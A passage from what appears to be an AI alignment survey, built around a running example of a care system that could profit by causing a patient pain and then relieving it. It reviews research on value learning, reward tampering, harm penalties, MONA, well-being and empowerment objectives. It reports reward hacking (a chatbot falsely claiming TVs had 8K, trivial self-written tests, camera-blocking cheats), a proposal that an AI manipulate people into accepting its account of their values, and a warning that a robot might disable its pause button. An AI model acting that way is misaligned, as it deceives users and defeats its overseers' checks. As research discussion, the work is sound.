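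*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory preferences, and working through the example suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine those preferences. Armstrong aims for an adequate result instead of a perfect one, and in 2019 put the chance that this approach could lead to a safe AI at a little over 10%.

As part of the plan, Armstrong suggested that if the combined utility function seemed safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it, since many would refuse to let a machine tell them what they want. A reader asked why people shouldn't be free to change the function, and warned that they would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation. I think the reader was right. Someone who rejects the system's account of their preferences may have noticed an error in it, and manipulating them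 into accepting it would remove the best check on the system's work.

Armstrong wants a theory of values because the practical ways of measuring them can give different results. Researchers can look at what people choose, say they want, regret, or would want under ideal conditions. In everyday life these measures mostly agree. Armstrong compares this to a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms, where a barometer and a thermometer give much the same information. In a place with more varied weather they wouldn't, and the measures of values could likewise diverge if a powerful AI put people in unfamiliar situations.

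The kidney stone is one such situation. The woman's choices show an intense desire for the drug, while her earlier statements show that she doesn't want a stone. Her regret afterwards may depend on how gently the pain ended, and her idealised self would weigh the whole day. A system that can cause the stone can also choose a situation that scores highly on whichever measure it uses.

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, objected to giving the idealised measure the same status as the others. Dai asked how we could expect to do any better than a group of people who set out, in ideal conditions, to discover what humans value. Armstrong replied that such a group could still go wrong because of social pressure or because the strange environment changed its members. Another participant pointed out that the group could anticipate this and take precautions. Armstrong agreed that wiser people would help,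 but didn't trust them to notice every problem that people today can already see.

Dai also worried that Armstrong's method could go wrong when people have terrible preferences about their preferences. For example, a man brought up to think he deserves to suffer might want to care less about his own pain, and the method could act on that wish. Armstrong would give such higher-order preferences less weight, but someone would then have to decide which ones are terrible.

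### Feedback after the consequences

A system can at least show people what its advice leads to before they judge it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary RLHF rewards a chatbot for making people optimistic, because they rate a conversation before they know how things will turn out. Their method simulates what the person would do next and what would follow, shows the result to an evaluator, and only then asks for a rating. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the outcome, so the chatbot can't raise its rating by making the outcome sound better than it is.

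Researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers, using another language model as both simulator and evaluator. With ordinary feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the shoppers' decisions fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the televisions on offer had 8K resolution, when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of them did.

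The team then had 200 people each shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs, and buyers could return the item. In the "value" row, an unsuitable purchase scores −1, no purchase scores 0, and a suitable purchase scores up to 1 at the lowest price.

| | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
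| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returning the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first row is almost a tie, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

The method assumes that people's preferences stay the same, which is reasonable for someone buying a television. A shopper who learns that her new set lacks 8K still wants 8K. If the advice had also changed what she wanted, her later rating would reflect the changed preferences, which is also the weakness of the final objective. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, would give his AI five out of five.

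Simulation has an advantage here because the evaluator doesn't have to live through the outcome. Suppose the evaluator reads about two possible days for the woman, one with ordinary help and one with a stone and then the drug. They would probably choose the day without the stone, because they haven't become grateful for the drug.

But as with comparisons of whole conversations, the evaluator would need to know what caused the distress. The shopping chatbot could affect the outcome only through what the customer decided to buy, so the simulator could safely omit everything else the chatbot did. A care system can act on the woman directly. If the simulator omits those actions, the stone will look like bad luck, and the evaluator will reward the system for relieving her distress.

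## Can a system be left with no incentive to cause the distress?

One way to stop a system from benefiting from distress it caused is to tell evaluators where the distress came from. Another is to keep learning from people's choices but design the objective so that the system gains nothing by changing the evidence or the person.

### Learning that the system can't steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function while already pursuing it. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to follow and adopts the answer as a goal. The goal of becoming a banker yields a reward of 10 and that of becoming a doctor yields 1, because banking is easier to succeed at.

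A learning process is unriggable if the reward function the system can expect to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever the system does. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the system's actions can reveal but not change. Whether the child's process has these properties depends on what the child believes about the parents:

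| What the child believes | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lowered the score by 1 point under either reward function, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. Asking the father would have scored higher under both reward functions.

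Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because learning about a fixed fact can't change, on average, what one expects it to be. The reverse is only partly true. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, but they may have to enlarge the set of possible worlds.

An unriggable learning process can still be unsafe. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and the system earns 1 if its colour wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it earns 1 if the other colour wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But a system that makes the swap earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

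Under the final objective, the care system adopts whatever ratings the woman holds at the end of a two-step day. This objective isn't even unriggable, because the system can choose its own reward function by deciding whether to make her ill.

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. They imagine telling a system to maximise the reward function that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. The system can forge the note. Forgery achieves nothing if the instruction is to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched the system on. For the woman, the system would use the ratings she would have held if it had never been switched on. She would have stayed healthy, so the painful plan scores −11.

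The team tested this in a small grid world where the reward was 10 for banking and 1 for medicine, minus 0.1 for each move. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The ordinary learner could predict that answer, but its reward function changed only if it asked, so it avoided the parents and chose banking. It calculated its reward as 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1. The counterfactual learner went straight to medicine and received 0.9. A care system that avoided asking the woman anything while she was well would make the same mistake as the ordinary learner.

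But a reward function can be beyond the system's influence and still be wrong. The AI in Armstrong's heroin model treated the person's utility function as a fixed fact and forced heroin on them anyway. The counterfactual can also yield the wrong ratings. If the woman was going to develop a stone that afternoon, she would have ended the day with her ill self's ratings. Under those ratings, a morning of ordinary help followed by the stone scores 0, while giving her the stone in the morning and the drug in the afternoon scores 9, so the system would bring her illness forward.

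Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To prevent rigging, designers would have to get a great deal right in advance, and would lose much of their ability to correct the system when it misunderstood someone.

### Cutting an arrow in the diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses a wider family of failures, in which an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its rewards instead of doing the intended task. One hypothetical agent is supposed to learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds, but finds that it gets more reward by altering its own reward function and avoiding correction. If the woman's pleas set the care system's reward, the system could tamper with it in a similar way by making her ill.

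Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, in which squares are the system's decisions, circles are facts about the world, diamonds are rewards, and arrows run from causes to effects. The system can have an incentive to control a fact only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that fact, to a reward. In the relief example, a path leads from the system's action, through the woman's illness, to the high reward for the drug.

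Removing an arrow from that path removes the incentive. Nobody can remove it from the world, since the system really could give her a stone, but a designer can remove it from the calculation the system uses to score its actions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) explain how in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Someone's political beliefs are an example. Here the delicate part is whether the woman has a stone:

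| Arrow | In the world | In the system's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| System's action → whether she has a stone | Present | Cut |
| Her surroundings → whether she has a stone | Present | Cut |
| System's action → her surroundings | Present | Kept |
| Whether she has a stone → reward | Present | Kept |
| Her surroundings → reward | Present | Kept |

The second cut matters because the system could otherwise act through her surroundings, for instance by emptying the house of water.

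To score an action, the system predicts how the delicate part would have developed under some default action, then calculates what its own action would earn in that case. If the default is to leave her alone, it scores "give her a stone, then the drug" as if she had stayed well. Giving her the stone earns nothing, and neither does giving a painkiller to someone without pain, so the plan scores 0, compared with 2 for helping her twice. If she develops a stone for some other reason, the system takes the stone as given, and the drug scores 9. The system therefore has an incentive to treat her pain but not to cause it, and the designer does not need to know the situation constant.

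Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent hurrying to an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates as if the person would stay put, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path.

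A system with no incentive to change something may still change it. Cutting the arrow removes the false reward for relief, but also the proper penalty for the pain. If a salty dinner pleases the woman and also gives her a stone, the system counts the pleasure and leaves out the stone. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the method is safe only where side effects are unlikely to be bad. In their simulation of a recommender system, users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Removing the incentive to change their tastes slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

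The designer also has to choose correctly what counts as delicate. If only kidney stones count, the system might hurt her some other way, but if pain itself counts, the system gets no credit for the drug, which works by changing her pain. Over several steps, the designer can't generally determine from experiments alone how much of an effect runs through one path, and so needs a simulator or further assumptions.

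### A penalty for harm

A system could instead keep every effect in its calculation and pay extra for the bad ones it causes. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

Because of the maximum, making someone better off counts as zero harm, not negative harm that could cancel out an injury to someone else. The system then maximises utility − λ × harm, where λ (lambda) sets how strongly it avoids doing harm.

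Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. But 10% of all patients would have recovered untreated and are killed by the second treatment. Its expected harm is therefore 0.1, while the first treatment's is 0, so the first ranks higher for any positive λ.

The definition covers a single action, so we treat the two-step plan of pain followed by relief as one action and use two steps of ordinary help as the default. The harm is then 2 − (−11) = 13.

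The penalty is useful if the system's objective includes something besides the woman's welfare. Suppose the company that runs the system gains 15 from selling her the drug. The painful plan then scores −11 + 15 = 4, which beats the 2 for helping her. With λ at 1, the penalty lowers the painful plan's score to −9, so the system helps her instead.

A harm penalty doesn't help the naive learner, which assigns the painful plan a value of 9 to her. The calculated harm is max(0, 2 − 9) = 0, so increasing λ has no effect. Counting harm separately at each step helps slightly. The learner values the painful morning at 0 and ordinary help at 1, so the calculated harm is 1. The plan then scores 9 − λ, which makes λ a fixed penalty for causing distress. To protect her, λ must exceed 7. Worse pain would require a larger λ, so choosing it still requires knowing how bad the harm is.

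Where the values are known, avoiding harm can mean giving up little benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their definition of harm to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Compared with the dose that worked best on average, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment. This includes rewards learned from human feedback, even if the feedback penalised harmful actions during training.

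### Approval before the outcome

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) change what the system gets credit for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, however late they come. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward plus a score from an overseer, who must judge how useful the action will be later without seeing what it leads to.

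With the naive learner's numbers, ordinary training credits the 9 earned in the afternoon to the morning's decision to cause the stone, so causing pain earns 9 in total while helping twice earns 2. Under MONA, causing the stone earns 0 in the morning and ordinary help earns 1, because the 9 counts only toward the afternoon's decision to give the drug. The system would cause the stone only if the overseer's approval of it exceeded their approval of ordinary help by more than 1, and an overseer who understood the proposal is very unlikely to approve of it that much. The overseer can also approve of reminding her to drink water, which the purely myopic objective would not reward.

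The team compared the two kinds of training in three settings, using the same rewards at each step. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even trivial ones. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, it was repeating one easy test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its "solution" returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on tests it hadn't written.

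In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary. By design, nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time, so an honest model could score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher by learning to describe English applicants' finances more gloomily than identical Welsh ones, and to reject applications with gloomy summaries. MONA's score stayed close to 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

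The third was a grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and push in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates from the original team's released data and adds a small pilot study of his own:

| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
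| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best pilot run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

"Exact" approval came from a policy that already did the task properly, which no real overseer could supply. In the pilot, the approval came from a model trained on examples, as it might in practice. The pilot's agent didn't cheat, but it rarely did anything useful either, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat. It had only 1,536 training steps, while the original runs had about a million.

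The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of a loan summary on the decision a separate, fixed model then made, the summariser learned to sway that model with its tone, and nationality affected decisions again. If an overseer waited to see how grateful the woman was in the evening before judging the morning's action, the 9 would count towards the approval again. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar objection to Liang and colleagues' hindsight feedback.

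MONA also can't prevent a trick that fits into one step. A companion app that says "before you go, I want to say one more thing" is rewarded for the conversation that follows if a step is a whole conversation, but not if a step is a single message. The system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, for example by describing a harmful drug as a routine test. It also won't learn good plans that its overseers can't understand. Partly for these reasons, the team didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for later ones whose misbehaviour people might be unable to detect.

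### What would have happened anyway

Counterfactual learning, path-specific objectives and harm penalties all compare the system's behavior with a baseline, and that baseline can include the coercion they are meant to prevent. Suppose the woman already has a stone, and a relative keeps her painkillers locked away. Without the system, she would spend two steps in untreated pain, for a total of −20. The system can give her the drug, which raises the total to −2, or sell it to her for savings she values at 5, which raises it to −7.

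| Baseline | Value | Harm of giving the drug | Harm of selling it for her savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would have happened without the system | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| The system gives her the drug | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| She is healthy and left alone | 0 | 2 | 7 |

Extortion counts as harmless under the first baseline, while everything the system can do counts as harm under the last, even providing a free painkiller. The middle row gives sensible answers, but only because someone has decided that she is owed the drug, which is the moral judgement that Nozick's second baseline requires.

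Counterfactual learning has the same problem. If the relative would have stood over her while she answered questions, then what she would have said without the system is what the relative wanted to hear. The system will act on that answer even though it can't influence it.

A third party can also give the system an excuse. Suppose a rival system was about to give the woman a stone and leave it untreated, putting her at −20. The care system gives her the stone first and then relieves her, leaving her at −11. Compared with what would otherwise have happened, it caused no harm and a benefit of 9. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have. They suggest measuring only the direct harm, by holding Eve's actual conduct fixed. Eve stole nothing, so without Alice's theft Bob would have kept his clubs. Measured this way, with ordinary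 help as the default, the care system's harm is 13 again.

But direct harm is sometimes the wrong measure. Richens and colleagues describe two cases with identical causal diagrams. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to stop Eve from stealing $2 from him. In the second, Alice kills Bob because it is the only way to spare him from being tortured to death. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first case, but many would deny it in the second. Richens and colleagues conclude that people are asking about different kinds of harm, and they leave the choice of measure, like the choice of default, to whoever uses the definition.

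*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes them to do worse than they could have. If the level is 0, selling the drug is harmful because the system could have given it away, while giving it away is harmless because the system had nothing better to offer. This definition fits the locked cabinet well, though someone still has to set the level.

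Richens and colleagues object that the definition blames people who couldn't have prevented the harm. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and a sniper shoots the soldier. A second sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried to rescue him. The test for causes allows us to assume that the second sniper still wouldn't have fired, in which case a rescue would have worked. So the definition counts the officer as having harmed the soldier, who would have died whatever the officer did.

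Measuring harm against doing nothing can rule out painful treatment that people want. Suppose an unpleasant procedure in the morning, worth −4, would prevent a stone worth −10 in the afternoon. Overall, the procedure leaves the woman 6 better off than doing nothing, so by Richens and colleagues' definition it does no harm. But if the system counts harm step by step, as it must to give the naive learner any protection, it counts a harm of 4 in the morning. The procedure then scores −4 − 4λ against −10 for doing nothing, so the system refuses it at any λ above 1.5, but the naive learner needed a λ above 7.

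MONA's overseer judges actions against a baseline of what they consider normal, even though the formula doesn't include one. An overseer who thinks it normal for relatives to control a patient's medicine may approve of the sale. But the overseer can also ask who locked the cabinet, which is an advantage over a formula.

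## Would measuring well-being or freedom of action work better?

An overseer looks beyond the recorded choices by asking who locked the medicine cabinet. A designer could go further and stop inferring values from choices, instead giving the system a target that it measures directly, such as how people feel or how much they are able to do.

### Adding up how people feel

Experienced welfare is how good or bad someone's life feels from moment to moment, added up over time. In the relief example, this gives the true values, −11 for pain followed by relief and 2 for ordinary help, so a system that maximised experienced welfare would help the woman twice. It would also give her the drug if she developed a stone on her own. The system wouldn't need to infer the situation constant, because the sum already includes the morning of pain.

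The naive learner went wrong by using a separate zero for each situation, so a scale of feelings must keep the same zero throughout. If all plans last equally long, it doesn't matter where that zero is, since adding 5 to every step raises both two-step plans by 10. But it does matter if the system can affect how long someone lives. On a scale from 0 for the worst agony to 10 for bliss, a day of near-agony still counts as +1, so the system could raise its score by prolonging a painful death. The zero must therefore mark the point where a feeling is neither good nor bad.

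The woman also has to report her feelings honestly. If the system gives morphine only to patients who rate their pain above 7, patients will learn to say 8. She must also use the numbers consistently. Suppose after a morning of agony she starts to call a feeling of −8 "neutral". She will then report the relieved state, which is really −1, as 7. Over three steps, the painful plan appears to score −10 + 7 + 7 = 4, compared with 3 for ordinary help, although its true value is −12. Comparing two people is harder still, because they may never have used the numbers the same way.

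Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for AI companies to offer a mode trained for long-term well-being, but warn that people get used to improvements, so a boost today may not last. If a lift to the shops no longer makes someone feel better by the tenth time, a system scored on people's feelings could score higher by withholding lifts until she misses them. It would also have little reason to cure a bedridden patient who has come to feel fine.

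Nothing in a sum of feelings rules out producing good feelings directly. Parfit's addictive drug would score about zero, because the injections feel neither good nor bad, so the system wouldn't make the offer that the summative desire theory recommends. But a drug that made every step feel like 20 would beat any ordinary life, and the system would give it even to someone who refused. (It wouldn't cause a kidney stone first, since two steps of bliss score 40 and pain followed by bliss scores only 10.)

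Unpleasant feelings can also be part of something good. Anderson and colleagues point out that women in labour and athletes in training may be in intense pain and very happy at the same time. The researchers therefore define well-being more broadly, as how well people function and how their lives turn out over the longer term.

### Rewarding improvement brings the error back

Developers could reward an AI system for how much better it makes people feel. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had 334 people discuss three random topics with a chatbot for about five minutes each, while another 193 wrote journal entries on the same range of topics. After each topic, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

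The chatbot group was happier on nine of the twelve topics, and its advantage was about 7 points larger for negative topics than for positive ones. A developer who rewarded that advantage would teach the chatbot to bring up hurt feelings instead of gratitude, although gratitude left the journal writers happiest and hurt feelings left them unhappiest. (The writers spent only about a minute on each topic, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.)

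The relief example shows how much depends on what the system counts. Suppose the woman starts the day at 0 and her mood falls back to 0 between lifts to the shops:

| What the system scores | Ordinary help | Pain, then relief |
|---|---|---|
| Her feeling at each step, added up | 2 | −11 |
| The rise in her mood each time it helps her | 2 | **9** |
| Her mood at the end of the day | 1 | −1 |

The middle row gives the same scores as the naive learner. The system counts the rise from −10 to −1 but not the fall from 0 to −10, because it wasn't helping her when her mood fell. If it also counted every fall, the changes would add up to her final mood minus her starting mood, which is the bottom row. That row gives the right answer here, but it scores a week of agony the same as a morning of it. If the drug left her at 2 instead of −1, the painful plan would outscore the other plan 2 to 1.

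Heffner and colleagues also found that people ended up happier when their messages, as rated by another AI model, grew more positive than their first one, but the tone of the first message mattered more. Taken at face value, the fitted weights imply that starting one point lower lowers final happiness by 2.20 points, and that recovering the point later raises it by 1.52. A system that measured how happy people ended up would therefore get a lower result by upsetting them and then cheering them up.

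### Training and testing AI on well-being

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used the mood of simulated users as a reward. A language model played users with problems such as academic stress and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to maximise the score at the end of the conversation. Its average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of the best commercial model they tested, and the share of conversations that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The team used the same simulator for training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what raises that simulator's scores.

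The bottom row of the table shows this reward. Upsetting users would have earned the model little, since they arrived with troubles already and the conversation ended if their mood fell to 0. But its instructions were to improve a friend's mood "or to make your relationship with them closer", and real users can become attached to a warm model that does nothing for their emotional health.

Anderson and colleagues would rather give people questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, days or weeks later. Developers could first use the answers to evaluate a model, then to train it once they had validated the measure. For example, they could train on comparisons of whole conversations, preferring those that people regret less. The main objections are that follow-ups are noisy, intrude on privacy and let a company decide what a good life is. Anderson and colleagues answer that people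 should opt in, share as little as possible and be able to overrule the model. Developers would still have to avoid measuring progress from the day someone signs up, because if people mostly sign up when they are miserable, a company could report more progress by making more people miserable.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,229 questions, covering seven areas of life from health to faith, to test how models treat people. It combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, which lowers the overall score sharply if a model does badly in any one area. A model that scored 90 in six areas and 10 in the seventh would get 66, compared with 79 under an ordinary average.

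In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 809 behaviours in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. They differed most in how often they avoided harmful behaviour, from 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. All did poorly at supporting people's learning. On average, they avoided harmful behaviour in this area, such as doing a student's work for them, just 16.3% of the time. An AI judge scored the conversations, and a majority of human experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

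Both tests evaluate a model's responses without collecting people's own reports of how they feel. ImpactBench conversations also last only six turns, too few to show harm that builds up over days.

### What a person is able to do and be

A bedridden patient who feels fine has still lost the ability to go anywhere. In Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, that loss matters regardless of how she feels about it. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) turns the approach into a formal model of when an AI system really assists someone.

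In this model, functionings are the things a person does or is, such as reading or being healthy. Reading library books takes eyesight, a library and a way to get there, so a person's resources, characteristics and society together determine which combinations of functionings are open to them. That set of combinations is the person's freedom. Their "real freedom" is the part of the set in which they reach a minimum level of every basic capability, such as bodily health and control over their surroundings. A combination is one of their best life plans if no other available combination does at least as well on all of their goals and better on at least one. The model doesn't add the goals into one number, so it can represent the prisoner who has no ranking of his brother and his friend.

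London and Heidari then set two conditions that any acceptable interaction must meet:

- It must not leave the person without any real freedom.
- For each of the person's best life plans, it must leave something at least as good by their own considered values.

Giving the woman a kidney stone breaks the first condition, because none of her options includes adequate health while she is in untreated agony. It also breaks the second, unless she can somehow still carry out her best plans. Relieving the pain afterwards doesn't make up for this, because the conditions are prohibitions, and no benefit is large enough to justify breaking them.

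Under a separate definition of benefit, an interaction is meaningfully beneficial if it improves someone's real freedom or best life plans, and only weakly beneficial if it adds a minor convenience, such as playing music on command. The drug is a meaningful benefit once the woman is ill. But this definition compares her options before and after the interaction, so a designer who rewarded the system for each benefit, without the two conditions, would reintroduce the original error.

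The conditions also leave some gaps. London and Heidari don't specify how long an interaction lasts, and they say that choosing its length is an ethical decision. If a designer treats the whole day as one interaction and the woman has fully recovered by evening, the day could meet both conditions. The minimum level also depends on a person's characteristics, so that the model can allow for profound disability. A system that assessed the minimum after injuring someone might therefore set it lower than it would have before.

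In this model, coercion means using force or threats to make someone choose from a worse set of options, without an independent right to restrict those options. A robber removes the option of keeping both wallet and life, and neither remaining option is as good by the victim's own values. Comparing the two sets reveals the wrong, whichever option the victim chooses. London and Heidari give the example of a relative who will withdraw care unless an older person accepts electronic monitoring. However, deciding whether someone has an "independent right" requires the same moral judgement as Wertheimer's theory.

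London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and don't intend anyone to run it as code. To apply it automatically, a system would first have to learn a person's considered values.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is easier to compute because it doesn't depend on what the options are worth. It measures how much a person's actions affect the future, usually as the mutual information between actions and later states of the world, which is how much an observer learns about the outcome from seeing the action. Someone who can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty has up to log₂ k bits of empowerment, so two outcomes give up to 1 bit and eight give up to 3.

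An assistant can increase a person's empowerment, meaning how much their actions influence what happens, without knowing what they want. For instance, it can move an obstacle out of the way. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to maximise "effective" empowerment, which depends on how the person behaves. A woman in pain who asks for relief 99 times out of 100 is so predictable that she has at most 0.08 bits of effective empowerment. The noisily rational rule turned the same consistency into a utility gap of 4.6. On a calm day, if she is equally likely to do any of eight things and each leads to a different outcome, she has 3 bits. This measure gives the assistant no incentive to elicit her pleas, but it also rates a novelist who writes every morning as nearly powerless.

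Myers and colleagues proved that, for an assistant that looks far enough ahead, more empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward a person earns. The proof assumes that people follow the noisily rational rule, can reach every state, and are no more likely to favour one state than another. Almost everyone is more likely to favour good health than illness, so the guarantee has little bearing on real people.

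In a test with no human participants, a simulated player in a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked scored 91 with the new empowerment assistant, 69 with an assistant that moved at random, 39 with one that inferred the player's reward, and 5 with one that used an earlier empowerment method.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming. Its assistant writes the predictable code and stops where the next step becomes hard to predict, leaving that decision to the programmer. The assistant raised a simulated programmer's success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a baseline assistant. In a study of 18 people, participants preferred it to another assistant 78% of the time. This study still relied on people's preferences to test the method, though choosing between two coding assistants involves little duress.

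### Human power as a goal

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead of measuring information. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that the person could achieve it, then square these probabilities, add them up and take the base-2 logarithm. Squaring gives more weight to goals the person can achieve reliably. Two goals that a person can achieve with certainty give log₂(2) = 1 bit, while four that the person can achieve only half the time give log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

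Suppose the woman can reach eight outcomes per step when she is at ease, such as visiting a friend or working in the garden. In untreated pain she can only lie down or call for help, and with the drug she can manage four things:

| Her situation | Outcomes she can reach | Power |
|---|---|---|
| At ease | 8 | 3 bits |
| In pain, with the drug | 4 | 2 bits |
| In untreated pain | 2 | 1 bit |

Two steps at ease give 3 + 3 = 6 bits, while pain followed by relief gives 1 + 2 = 3 bits, so the system leaves her healthy. If she is already ill, the drug doubles her options, so the system supplies it. Having only one option is always worth 0 bits, so nobody has to choose a zero point for each situation.

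(Heitzig and Potham's system doesn't simply add up bits. If we leave out one exponent, each step scores −1 divided by the number of outcomes, so that losing power hurts more when someone has little. The plans then score −0.25 and −0.75, in the same order.)

The system also has a reason to keep people calm, because its model of people allows for mistakes, and someone who often picks the wrong option has less power to reach their goals. For the same reason, it limits how many options it offers. With the settings Heitzig and Potham used, the best number is about e^β − 1, where β is the reliability in the noisily rational rule. That is about 19 options for someone with a β of 3, but only about 2 if their β falls to 1.

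In a small grid world, a robot trained this way fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of a person's way in all five training runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham also warn that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate, and might disable its own pause button if it considered itself very useful.

### What a count of options leaves out

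If power is measured by counting options, a prisoner whose interrogator lets him choose which of 16 friends to betray has 4 bits of power, more than the woman has on a good day. Myers and colleagues mention the opposite case, in which having a child leaves a family with fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to prevent families from having children. London and Heidari avoid both mistakes by asking which options matter to the person, though this means the assistant has to find out which ones do.

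Someone can also suffer without losing options. If the woman does all eight of her usual activities in agony, she still has 3 bits. A painkiller that made her too drowsy to garden would count as a loss.

Counting options can reproduce a version of the relief example. Suppose the system installs a device that hurts her until she presses a switch, and she can do any of her eight activities with the pain on or off. If the designer counts each combination as a different outcome, she now has 16 outcomes, or 4 bits, so the device has increased her measured power.

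Power for one person can also cost someone else theirs. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that served one user in a small grid world while a bystander went about their own business. They trained assistants either to empower the user or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less control than under an assistant that acted at random, in 100 layouts for each row:

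| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that empowered the user did less damage than the one that inferred the user's goal, especially when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise to remove. They also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective, alongside the user's. In 106 layouts where the assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

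Heitzig and Potham's formula protects a person's last choice. If two people have two outcomes each, the total is −½ − ½ = −1. Leaving one of them with a single outcome brings the total below −1, no matter how many the other gains. But the formula allows other trades. Suppose the woman has eight outcomes and her neighbour has two, for a total of −0.625. If giving her a kidney stone cut hers to two but somehow raised his to 16, the total would improve to about −0.56, so the system would give her the stone.

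## Would learning reasons, norms or agreed principles work better?

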